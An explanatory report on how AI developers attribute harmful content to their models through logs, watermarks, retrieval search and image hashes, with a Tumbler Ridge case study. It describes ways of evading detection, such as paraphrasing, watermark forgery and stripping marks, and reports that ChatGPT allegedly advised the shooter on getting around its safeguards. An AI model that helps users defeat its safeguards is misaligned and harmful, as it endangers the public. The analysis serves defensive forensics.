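# Can an AI developer tell whether a harmful artifact came from its own model?

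## What the question asks and what counts as evidence

Attributing AI-generated content means working out which AI model, and sometimes which user account, produced a given image, recording, text or piece of code. This matters most when the item does harm, as with a faked recording of a politician, a threatening letter or a program that breaks into computers. Investigators, journalists and courts then turn to the company that trained the suspected model (the developer), because it may hold copies of the model's output and the keys needed to detect hidden marks in it. The developer also needs the answer because it may have to close an account, pass a name to the police, repair a safeguard or publicly deny an accusation. A false attribution would undermine any of these actions.

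### Four questions in one

"Did your model make this?" usually combines four questions. Did an AI system make the harmful item (the artifact)? If so, which model family did it come from, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude? Did this developer's own model make it? Which account asked for it?

Ordinary "AI detectors" assess only whether AI was involved. They have become good at this for text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on single documents with a plain prompt. The model identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Synthetic images are harder to detect after re-digitisation, in which someone captures the picture afresh. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports that several established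 detectors recognised between 0.1% and 46.3% of such images. Even a perfect detector of this kind would give a developer little evidence about whether its own model made a picture, since dozens of other generators could have made it.

Identifying the model family that a text resembles narrows the possible sources, but a text can read like Claude's and come from a model that Anthropic did not train. The best models that Desai and colleagues tested named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook the writing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason, since a model trained on another model's outputs may pick up that model's style as well as its skill.

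The developer only has to determine whether the artifact came from its own model or from anything else. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (Thieu, Zhang and Bai, 2026) frames the problem this way, using a classifier to separate the images of one target generator, such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3, from real photographs and the output of all other generators. This is hard because new generators keep appearing, and a classifier has no examples from those released after its training. Thieu and colleagues got substantially better results on unfamiliar generators by adding unlabelled images from the internet to the training data.

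The meaning of "made" is also somewhat unclear. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, a signal shows that an OpenAI tool processed the content, but not whether the tool generated it or only edited it. Someone who uploads a real photograph and asks ChatGPT to brighten it may get back a file with OpenAI's signal.

Tracing an artifact to an account takes more evidence than tracing it to a model. OpenAI's signals contain nothing about the user, the organisation or the prompt, so the link has to come from stored records or from a mark that differs for each user. Identifying the account still doesn't establish who was responsible, because people share accounts, thieves take them over, and the person who publishes an image may not be the one who generated it. Jia and colleagues conclude that attribution should stop at the narrowest level that the evidence justifies.

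### Confirmed, ruled out, undetermined

A developer can give one of three answers. It can confirm that the artifact came from its model if the evidence is strong enough that a chance match or a forgery is not a serious possibility. It can rule its model out if it found no trace of the artifact in a place where there would almost certainly be one had the model produced it. Otherwise the origin is undetermined, as it is after most searches that find nothing.

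How strong the evidence must be depends on what the developer plans to do next. Jia and colleagues point out that a detector score may justify a closer look but still be far too weak for a public accusation.

A developer needs three possible answers (yes, no and unknown), but software tends to return only two. OpenAI's checking service reports each signal as "detected" or "not_detected". *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, tells users to treat the negative result as an absence of evidence. The file may still have come from OpenAI if someone stripped the metadata, compression damaged the watermark, or an older model produced it. A developer that treats "not_detected" as proof that its model didn't make the file risks issuing a false denial. It can rule out its model without a detector if the artifact was circulating before the model existed.

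### Four methods and who can use them

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a paper on tracing generated images, sorts attribution methods into proactive and passive. Proactive methods depend on steps the developer took in advance, such as attaching a record or hiding a signal. Passive methods use traces the model leaves without those steps.

The most direct method is for the developer to keep a log of prompts and outputs and compare the artifact with everything in it. The comparison usually relies on a similarity score, since someone may have edited the text after copying it. Only the holder of the log can run this search, so outsiders must ask for it or go to court, and the reliability of the result depends on which records were kept. The method also raises a privacy problem. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for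 the European Commission, warns that storing every output would leave users unable to exercise their right under European law to have conversations erased.

Developers can also mark what their models produce. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about how, when and with which tool it was made. The common standard, C2PA, adds a digital signature that exposes any later tampering. A watermark is part of the content itself, such as a slight bias in a language model's choice of words, and detecting it requires the right detector. Anyone with suitable software can read the metadata, but the developer usually decides who can check for the watermark. OpenAI lets the public check images, audio and PDFs, but limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions it has approved.

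Statistical fingerprinting looks for habits that nobody put there, such as favoured phrases or regularities in the noise of an image. Outsiders can use it as well as the developer can, given enough sample outputs to learn from. (Puccetti uses "fingerprinting" for something different, a database of signatures computed from the outputs, which is closer to a log.)

The last method, a reproduction attempt, is to run the suspected model again and see whether it produces the same artifact or one like it. Anyone with access to the model can try this, although the developer may also be able to restore a retired version or switch off filters. Success shows that the model could have made the artifact, but not that it did. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) stresses that when two models can both produce a text, one cannot tell from the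 text which of them wrote it.

### Whose computers ran the model

A developer sees the most when its model is hosted, meaning that the model runs on machines the developer controls and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, outputs and uploads in ChatGPT, and a trained team that helps review reports from users. But a developer does not necessarily keep what it sees. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not by default keep prompts and outputs from its programming interface, except those from its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. It may also keep, for up to two years, material that its safety systems flag.

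Many businesses use the same models through a cloud provider, which may hold the logs instead of the developer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps the prompts and outputs of the Claude Fable models for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not share them with Anthropic. AWS keeps no prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, so a search of those records would miss anything the classifier did not flag.

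Who holds the data depends on the product as well as the cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Arrangements also change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers had to let prompts and outputs go to Anthropic if they wanted that model. AWS now calls the setting "legacy" and shares no content with model providers. An investigator therefore needs to know how and when the user reached the model. When a company builds its own app on a developer's model, the developer typically sees the app maker's account, and only the app maker can say which customer typed the prompt.

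A developer that has released an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, can seldom rule that model out as an artifact's source. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer has no log or account to look up, and watermarks work poorly too. Puccetti explains that the usual text watermark adjusts the choice of words during generation, in code separate from the model's weights (the numbers set in training), so a user can simply delete that step. Developers can instead build a mark into the weights, which survives changes to the code, but further training can remove it, and detecting it requires longer texts.

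### How far a hit or a miss should move belief

Suppose an investigator initially estimates a 5% chance that an artifact came from the developer's model, based on what they already know, such as how many other tools could have made it. Suppose also that the developer's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 artifacts that come from the model, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one of every 100 artifacts from elsewhere.

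Now imagine 10,000 such cases. In 500 of them the model made the artifact, and the detector flags 450. In the other 9,500 it did not, and the detector flags 95 anyway. Of the 545 hits, 450 are right, so a hit raises the chance from 5% to about 83%. Of the 9,455 misses, 50 are wrong, so a miss lowers it to about 0.5%. With p for the starting chance, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, the general rule is:

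chance after a hit = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

chance after a miss = p·(1 − s) / (p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

Jia and colleagues apply the formula for a hit to the broader question of whether an item is synthetic. With the same detector and a starting chance of 1%, only about 48% of the flagged items would be synthetic. That share depends a good deal on the starting chance, which careful people may disagree about.

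The example so far assumes that every output carries the signal. Coverage is the share of outputs that do, which depends on how many received the signal and how many of those kept it through screenshots, compression and editing. If a developer marks half of its outputs and the mark survives in 80% of those, coverage is 40%, so only 200 of the 500 artifacts from the model carry the signal. The detector flags 180 of those 200 and misses 320 of the 500 (ignoring a few chance hits on unmarked ones). In the formulas, s becomes coverage times sensitivity, here 36%. After a hit, the probability that the artifact came from the model is now 180 out of 275, or about 65%. After a miss, it is 320 out of 9,725, or about 3.3%, not far below the 5% at the start.

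| Illustrative case, starting from 5% | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives, full coverage | 83% | 0.5% |
| Same detector, 40% coverage | 65% | 3.3% |
| 100% sensitivity, 1% false positives, 40% coverage | 68% | 3.1% |
| 90% sensitivity, one false positive in a million, 40% coverage | over 99.9% | 3.3% |

A better detector hardly strengthens a miss as evidence that the artifact came from elsewhere, because no detector can find a signal that is absent. Cutting false positives to one in a million, which Puccetti mentions as desirable for providers with heavy traffic, makes a hit close to conclusive, so confirming an attribution depends heavily on the false positive rate. Fewer false positives don't help a developer rule its model out, which depends on coverage, the share of the model's outputs that carry the signal.

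The calculation leaves out forgery, because a false positive rate covers only accidental matches. Puccetti describes attackers who learn a watermarking scheme and write it into their own texts, or who change a few words of a genuine output so that it becomes abusive but keeps the watermark. An investigator also can't safely repeat the calculation with a second detector as if it provided independent evidence. Jia and colleagues caution that seemingly independent signals may fail together, for instance when someone passes an image through a second generator.

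Measured detection rates for text fall well short of the ideal case. When OpenAI tested its watermark in the 24 official EU languages, detection rates at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, before it strengthened the signal in languages with lower rates. These rates apply only to text that OpenAI had watermarked. It watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and API customers have to turn the feature on themselves.

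The law fills only some of the gaps. The duty to mark AI output starts on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Older artifacts may therefore carry no mark. The code is voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, it makes logging optional and exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) from watermarking. A three-sentence threatening note would fall below that limit.

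Coverage is probably lower among harmful artifacts than among outputs in general, because a person planning a deepfake can choose an unmarked model or try to remove the mark from the file. A developer needs the figure for harmful artifacts before it denies that its model was the source, but that figure is harder to measure.

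## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: what one company's chat logs can show

Investigators sometimes know who the person is before they have any AI output to trace. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The police had her name, and OpenAI had to find out what she had typed into its chatbot, ChatGPT, and how it had replied. OpenAI's logs are now evidence in dozens of lawsuits against the company, which cites them to argue that she also used a competitor's chatbot.

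### The ban and the second account

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting that the company had banned the account but had not referred it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referral and would now refer the same account.

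The parties dispute what happened inside the company. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and its global affairs team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part. Chat logs can't resolve this dispute because they contain only what the user and the model wrote, not what employees said to each other.

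After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the system missed her, so for months the company held her conversations without knowing they were hers.

The two sides also disagree about how hard it was to link the two accounts. OpenAI called the second account an evasion of its safeguards. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the plaintiffs claim that she followed the advice of OpenAI's customer service, which told users with deactivated accounts that they could open another with the same email address after 30 days. If she used the same address, OpenAI could have linked the accounts by comparing their email addresses. O'Leary did not say which detail eventually linked them.

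### From a name to a conversation

The investigator gathers details that identify the person, such as email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and devices, and the developer searches for accounts that match. A legal name is less useful because many people share one and users can often register under any name. Each matching account may reveal another address or card, which is added to the search until no new accounts turn up. The developer then retrieves the conversations stored under those accounts.

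OpenAI's help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account* gives an idea of the details the company can use to link accounts. OpenAI asks people who file an appeal to provide their user ID and, if they have noticed unauthorised charges, the last four digits of the card and the billing zip code. There are only 10,000 possible sets of four digits, so among a million cards about 100 would share any given set. Adding the zip code would usually leave one. Devices and home internet connections are less reliable, because families share them. An investigator who accepts weak matches will find more of the suspect's accounts, but will also read the conversations of relatives and strangers and may attribute them to the suspect.

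When a search of chat logs finds a conversation, it gives about the best available evidence of origin. The log links each reply to an account and a time, so nobody has to infer the source from writing style or a watermark. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are mainly about what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny the chatbot's conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

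Linking an account to a person is less certain, because somebody else may have been typing. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said soon after the shooting that it was reviewing electronic devices, social media and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). A browser history could help confirm who used an account, and might reveal accounts that OpenAI never found.

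A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The person may have an account that shares no identifier with the known ones, may have deleted the chats, or may have used OpenAI's models through another company's app. Companies also routinely delete old records unless something stops them. In May 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI could therefore confirm that ChatGPT sent particular replies to Van Rootselaar's two accounts, but it could not rule out a third account.

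Searching one person's chat logs exposes fewer people than starting from an artifact, which may require searching every user's outputs. But it opens up that person's whole history, including what they wrote about their health and about people who never used the service. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones. Stopping new accounts affects other people too, because a company has to keep some identifying details after a ban and check new customers against them.

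### How the conversations became public

In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (Mother Jones, 2026) noted that the public still did not know what the second account contained. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. Later that month the government of British Columbia announced its own suit, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused its request for the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The magazine Mother Jones then reported parts of the conversations, relying on unnamed sources.

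The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley replied that the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that the press had already published many of the messages. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding concerns what OpenAI showed in one dispute over sealing, so it probably doesn't settle whether the Act protects chatbot conversations in general.

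Corley allowed redactions of operational guidance on weapons and references to third parties. She refused to allow redactions of some other sensitive passages because ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor were a central issue in the cases.

The public still does not have the full record. The ruling covered the complaints and some of the plaintiffs' briefs, which quote from the chats. The complete logs are an exhibit to the British Columbia complaint, and Bot Mutiny reports that the parties have not yet argued over how much of that exhibit to seal.

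### The remark about Grok

A few days after the ruling, OpenAI's own excerpts from the logs became public. The company had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits weeks earlier, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), but a version of the filing without most of the redactions came out only on 7 December. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026), a Bloomberg report, covers the filing (which it dates to 6 December). In it, OpenAI says its logs suggest that Van Rootselaar also used other chatbots, including Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Until then, ChatGPT had been the only chatbot known to be connected to the attack.

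OpenAI cites logs from October 2025 in which Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT to compile everything it remembered about her so that she could give it to another AI model. It also cites at least one conversation in which she complained about a refusal. "Bro grok would've done it," she wrote, adding that she had run out of messages on Grok and had come to ChatGPT to continue. OpenAI also says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she said she disliked its newer versions and would switch to another tool.

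The complaint about the refusal is fairly good evidence that she had used Grok, because running out of messages is a specific, mundane detail that anyone with Grok's records could check. It isn't proof, since people sometimes tell a chatbot that a competitor would help to try to change its answer.

The message is much weaker evidence about what Grok produced. Her wish to "continue" suggests that Grok had gone along with at least the start of her request. But "would've done it" is a prediction, and OpenAI's log contains none of Grok's replies. She may have been wrong about what Grok would do next, or Grok may already have refused part of the request. OpenAI also says that she was using Grok to "avoid OpenAI's safety features", but the message that Mekelburg quotes does not fully support that motive.

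The fall in usage is only weak evidence that she moved to Grok. She could also have moved to another chatbot, lost interest in chatbots or opened a third ChatGPT account. OpenAI can count her use only on the accounts it has linked to her.

The request for her memories doesn't mention another model, but it might lead to firmer evidence. If ChatGPT wrote the summary and she pasted it into Grok, both companies may have stored the same text, and SpaceXAI could search for it. SpaceXAI could also look for accounts under her email addresses and phone numbers, and check whether one of them reached its message limit shortly before she complained to ChatGPT. Of the two companies, only SpaceXAI could confirm from its records what Grok wrote. Finding nothing would not rule Grok out, because its search could fail in the same ways as one by OpenAI.

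SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The RCMP told Bloomberg that it had obtained information from social media and digital platform providers, and that every company that received a judicial request had cooperated. Its statement names no companies, so the police may already have Grok's records or may never have asked for them. The plaintiffs could also seek those records. Edelson PC, a law firm that represents victims, promises in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) to follow up if the investigation implicates other platforms.

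### A defendant that holds the evidence

OpenAI has an interest in the Grok theory because a court may hold it less responsible if another chatbot helped the shooter. OpenAI also chose which messages to put in its filing. There is no sign that it invented any, and doing so would be reckless because its opponents have the logs too. The more realistic worry is that it quoted selectively, as it accuses the plaintiffs of doing.

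According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts suggest that the safeguards often worked, but we can't calculate a refusal rate without the total number of comparable requests, and the counts don't show what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. If a user tries 20 wordings of a dangerous request and gets 19 refusals and one full answer, the model has refused 95% of the time, but the user still has the answer. This possibility matters here because Mother Jones reported, according to The Canadian Press, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards.

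After a killing, the company has a conflict of interest even before anyone files a lawsuit, because it decides how thoroughly to search its records and each additional account it finds may add to its liability. To its credit, OpenAI told the police about the second account, though this did not help it in court or in public. Outsiders still cannot tell how thorough the search was. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems examine them.

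Court disclosure corrects much of this problem because the complete logs let the plaintiffs read each quoted message in context, count the refusals again and show the judge anything OpenAI left out. But the plaintiffs also want to win, so their extracts need the same checking. The public can check them only if the court releases most of the record.

The "complete" logs cover only the accounts that OpenAI linked to the shooter and the conversations it still had, so disclosing them does not correct a search that was too narrow. Checking whether anything is missing requires evidence from outside the company, such as the devices that the police examined. The coroner's inquest in British Columbia may provide another chance to check. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI in the events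 before the shooting.

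## An experiment in searching 15 million stored outputs

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had a name and looked for that person's conversations. An investigator who has only an anonymous threatening letter must compare its text with everything the model has written for anyone. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this kind of search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), and claimed to be the first to show that it could work.

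Krishna and colleagues first showed that paraphrasing could easily defeat the detectors of the time. They trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs, changing words and reordering sentences while keeping the meaning. DetectGPT, a detector that looks for statistical traces of machine writing, recognised 70.3% of texts from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL before paraphrasing and 4.6% afterwards. Paraphrasing changes the wording that such detectors measure but keeps most of the content, so the researchers searched for the content instead.

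### How the search works

The developer stores every output and builds a searchable index of them. Krishna and colleagues tried two kinds of index. BM25, a long-established search formula, ranks the stored outputs by the words they share with the artifact and gives rare words more weight, so a shared surname counts for much more than a shared "the". P-SP turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

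The search then finds the closest record and scores it. For embeddings the score is the cosine similarity, where a is the artifact's embedding and b is the record's:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1. With P-SP, pairs of human translations of the same passage averaged 0.76, while random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. For BM25, Krishna and colleagues scored the best match by word overlap. If the artifact has 100 words, the record has 120 and they share 80, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 120), or about 0.73.

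Finally, the developer chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a match. A high threshold finds only outputs with few or no edits. A lower one also finds heavily edited outputs, but it wrongly matches more human-written texts.

### What the experiment found

The first test used only 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2 XL to general questions. Krishna and colleagues set every detector to flag 1% of human-written answers.

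| Method | Original answers found | Heavily paraphrased answers found |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's text classifier of the time | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| Search by meaning (P-SP) | 100% | 87.7% |
| Search by words (BM25) | 100% | 97.8% |

Searching by words worked better than searching by meaning, even on paraphrases, which is a little surprising. Most rewording probably leaves names, numbers and technical terms unchanged.

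For a larger test, the researchers used 15 million outputs from each of two models, one trained to continue books and the other to continue Wikipedia articles. They paraphrased 2,000 outputs and searched for the originals by matching words. The search found 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones, again with a false positive rate of 1%. With only a million stored outputs, it had found 98.3% and 90.0%. A bigger store gives human-written texts more chances to match something, so the match threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and the search then misses more paraphrases.

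If the chance that the model wrote the artifact starts at 5%, the Wikipedia figures imply that a hit would raise it to about 81% and a miss would lower it to about 1%. These estimates hold only if the store is complete and the alternative to the model is a human writer. Krishna and colleagues measured their 1% false positive rate only on human-written text. A developer also needs to know how often the search wrongly matches text from a competitor's model.

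### Research since 2023

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues soon reported in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the search still found nearly all the outputs after one round of paraphrasing, but that its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60% after five rounds.

Other researchers have tried to avoid keeping a complete store. *SEFD* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2024) argues that storing and searching every response takes too much space and computing power. It instead searches a small, constantly updated pool of texts and uses an ordinary detector when nothing in the pool is similar. *FAID* (2025) adds a database of example texts to help a classifier handle text from models it wasn't trained on, because the classifier alone lost 15–30% of its performance on unfamiliar data. These systems may be useful to a forum or a university, but they don't help much with attributing a text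 to one developer, because the text can resemble the examples without being in anyone's log.

Krishna and colleagues wanted to know whether a text was AI-generated. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon can now usually detect AI-generated text without a store of outputs, so a store is now useful mainly for tracing a text to an account.

The first draft of the EU's code on marking AI content required logging "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional, according to Freshfields. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the final version, according to the European Commission (2026).

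### From 15 million records to 10 billion

Suppose an unrelated record has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching the artifact. Call this chance q and the number of records N. Then:

expected number of false matches = q·N

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With 15 million records, the expected number of false matches is 0.15, and the chance of at least one is about 14%. With 10 billion records, the search would return about 100 false matches, and the true source, if it is in the records, would be mixed in with them.

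Ten billion records is a realistic number. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so at one reply per message the store would reach 10 billion records in four days.

The experiment implies a lower chance of a false match per record. If 1% of human-written texts matched something among 15 million records, then q was roughly 1 in 1.5 billion. At the same threshold, a search of 10 billion records would still give about seven false matches. Keeping the chance of any false match at 1% would require a q of one in a trillion, and the stricter threshold would miss more edited outputs. Krishna and colleagues could not test this. They estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT outputs would cost about $1 million, and concluded that only a provider could run an experiment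 of that size.

The formula for the chance of at least one false match assumes that every record has the same small chance of matching and that the matches are independent. (Calculating the expected number of false matches requires only the average chance.) Real records are not independent. If thousands of users have asked for a letter of complaint to a landlord, such a letter may match hundreds of records, while a rambling letter full of private details may match none. A developer should therefore estimate the false match rate using texts of the same kind as the artifact, because the average across all texts is a poor estimate for a particular one.

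Hardware is a smaller obstacle than He and colleagues suggest, at least for a large developer. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's outputs would fill 5 terabytes and a laptop could search them in 130 seconds. By the same arithmetic, 2.5 billion replies a day of 500 tokens each would fill about 190 terabytes a month, which the laptop could search in under an hour and a half. A company that runs data centres can easily store and search that much text, but the privacy risk of keeping every output is harder to reduce.

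Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting the search to the period when someone probably generated the text. If a letter mentions Monday's news and arrives on Tuesday, the investigator may need only a day or so of records. With a q of 1 in 100 million, one day of ChatGPT replies would give about 25 false matches, compared with about 9,000 for a whole year.

### Texts that match by chance

Short texts are the most obvious problem. When Krishna and colleagues cut their paraphrased passages to 20 words, the search found fewer than 25% of them. Performance improved with length until about 50 tokens (fewer than 40 English words), then levelled off. Many stored outputs can resemble a single sentence, so the similarity threshold has to be high enough to exclude them, but a threshold that high also excludes the correct output if someone has reworded it.

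Length doesn't help much if the task leaves little freedom in wording. Two translation services may produce the same words for the same sentence, and so may a human translator. Ransom demands, phishing emails and bomb threats also tend to follow patterns, so a match on their standard phrases is weak evidence. A match on an unusual mistake or an invented name is much stronger evidence.

Language models can recite widely copied passages from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, so an artifact may match a stored output even though a human wrote it long before. Krishna and colleagues recommend searching the training data as well. If the artifact turns up in both places, the model probably memorised it. The offender may still have got the text from the model, but could also have got it from any website that carries it.

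Text from another developer's model is a greater concern because it can lead a company to take the blame for a competitor's output. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models and found word-for-word overlaps between different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how alike the models are. They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, the earlier paper's threshold for similarity, even though the answers expressed different ideas. They argue that much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

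This disagreement hardly matters for attribution, because either way, if one person asks Claude for a threatening letter and another asks ChatGPT for a similar one, the two letters may get a high similarity score. If 1,000 stored outputs answered that request, a threshold of 0.8 could count 200 to 320 of them as matches even if their ideas differed. A developer could guard against this by giving rival models the same requests and setting its threshold above the scores their answers get. Long identical passages are better evidence than a high score for similar meaning, unless the passages come from a common source.

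### When the user supplied the text

A search can also find a perfect match to something the model didn't write. Suppose a woman receives a threatening letter, pastes it into ChatGPT and asks it to correct the spelling before she shows the letter to the police. ChatGPT returns the letter with a few changes, and the developer stores the reply. A later search finds the letter under her account.

About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, translate or otherwise modify the user's own text, according to United Nations University. Someone could also run another person's writing through a model deliberately, to make the search flag it. Sadasivan and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase human-written passages, which added the paraphrases to the stored outputs. The search then flagged the human originals every time. The researchers give the example of a teacher who frames a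 student by running the student's essay through the model.

The time of the record and the prompt usually reveal what happened:

| What the log shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The output is older than the artifact, and the prompt contains only instructions | The model composed the text |
| The output is older than the artifact, and the prompt contains most of the text | The model edited or repeated someone's draft |
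| The output is newer than the artifact's first appearance | A user pasted in a copy |
| Many accounts have nearly the same output | The text is formulaic or widely copied |

An output generated after the letter arrived cannot be its source. An earlier output might be, but its timestamp doesn't prove it. The letter may have circulated privately before anyone reported it, so an output from an hour before its first known appearance could come from somebody who already had a copy.

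The prompt is therefore at least as important as the output, but a developer that follows the EU code may not have it. The code's final text, published by the European Commission, limits optional logging to output data and creates no general commitment to keep prompts. With a log of outputs alone, a developer could confirm that its model returned a text but often couldn't tell whether the model had composed it.

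Prompts can also help the search itself. Someone may generate a long text in small pieces, feeding each piece into the next prompt, so that no single output contains the whole. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching prompts and outputs joined together, which would find the assembled text. But it would also find more text that users pasted in, so the investigator would have to check which part of the match came from the user.

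### Images and code

The usual approach for images is to store a perceptual hash, a short code computed from each picture, instead of the picture itself. A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when someone compresses, brightens or crops the picture, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ divide an image into squares and measure the shading in each, so they stop working when someone crops the picture and shifts the squares.

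*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents DinoHash, a hash designed to cope with cropping. A neural network extracts the image's main features and reduces them to 96 bits. The developer keeps a register of these hashes, and a suspect image matches an entry if enough bits agree. In tests that imitated screenshots with further edits, DinoHash preserved more bits than Apple's NeuralHash or a watermark called Stable Signature.

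If each bit of an unrelated image has an even chance of matching, the false positive rate for a threshold of t bits is the chance of getting at least t heads in 96 coin tosses. For 72 bits that is about 1 in 2 million, which would give nearly 5,000 false matches in a register of 10 billion images. For 80 bits it is about 1 in 100 billion, or a 10% chance of one false match in the register. But with an 80-bit threshold, the developer will miss any genuine image that editing has reduced to 75 matching bits.

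Singhi and colleagues calculated their false positive rates with this formula because the rates were too small to measure. The formula is reasonable for unrelated pictures, but it may greatly underestimate the false positive rate for two portraits of the same politician in the same pose. Investigators should compare the actual pictures before accepting a match, but they can't if the developer has kept only hashes.

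Forgery is also possible. Other researchers have altered images so that NeuralHash gave them the hash of a different picture. Singhi and colleagues trained DinoHash to resist such changes, and they encrypt the register so that attackers cannot read its hashes. But an attacker who can run the hashing software could still compute the hash of a picture they generated through the service. The European Commission's code suggests direct logging for text and "fingerprinting", probably in Puccetti's sense, for images and audio.

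Code can go into the same kind of store as text but needs different preparation. Plagiarism checkers for programming courses typically ignore comments and variable names and compare the remaining structure, and a developer could do the same with the code in its log. Chance matches would be common, because programmers and models reuse the same libraries, standard routines and published examples. A match on an unusual combination of steps or a distinctive bug is stronger evidence than a match on a routine that opens a network connection.

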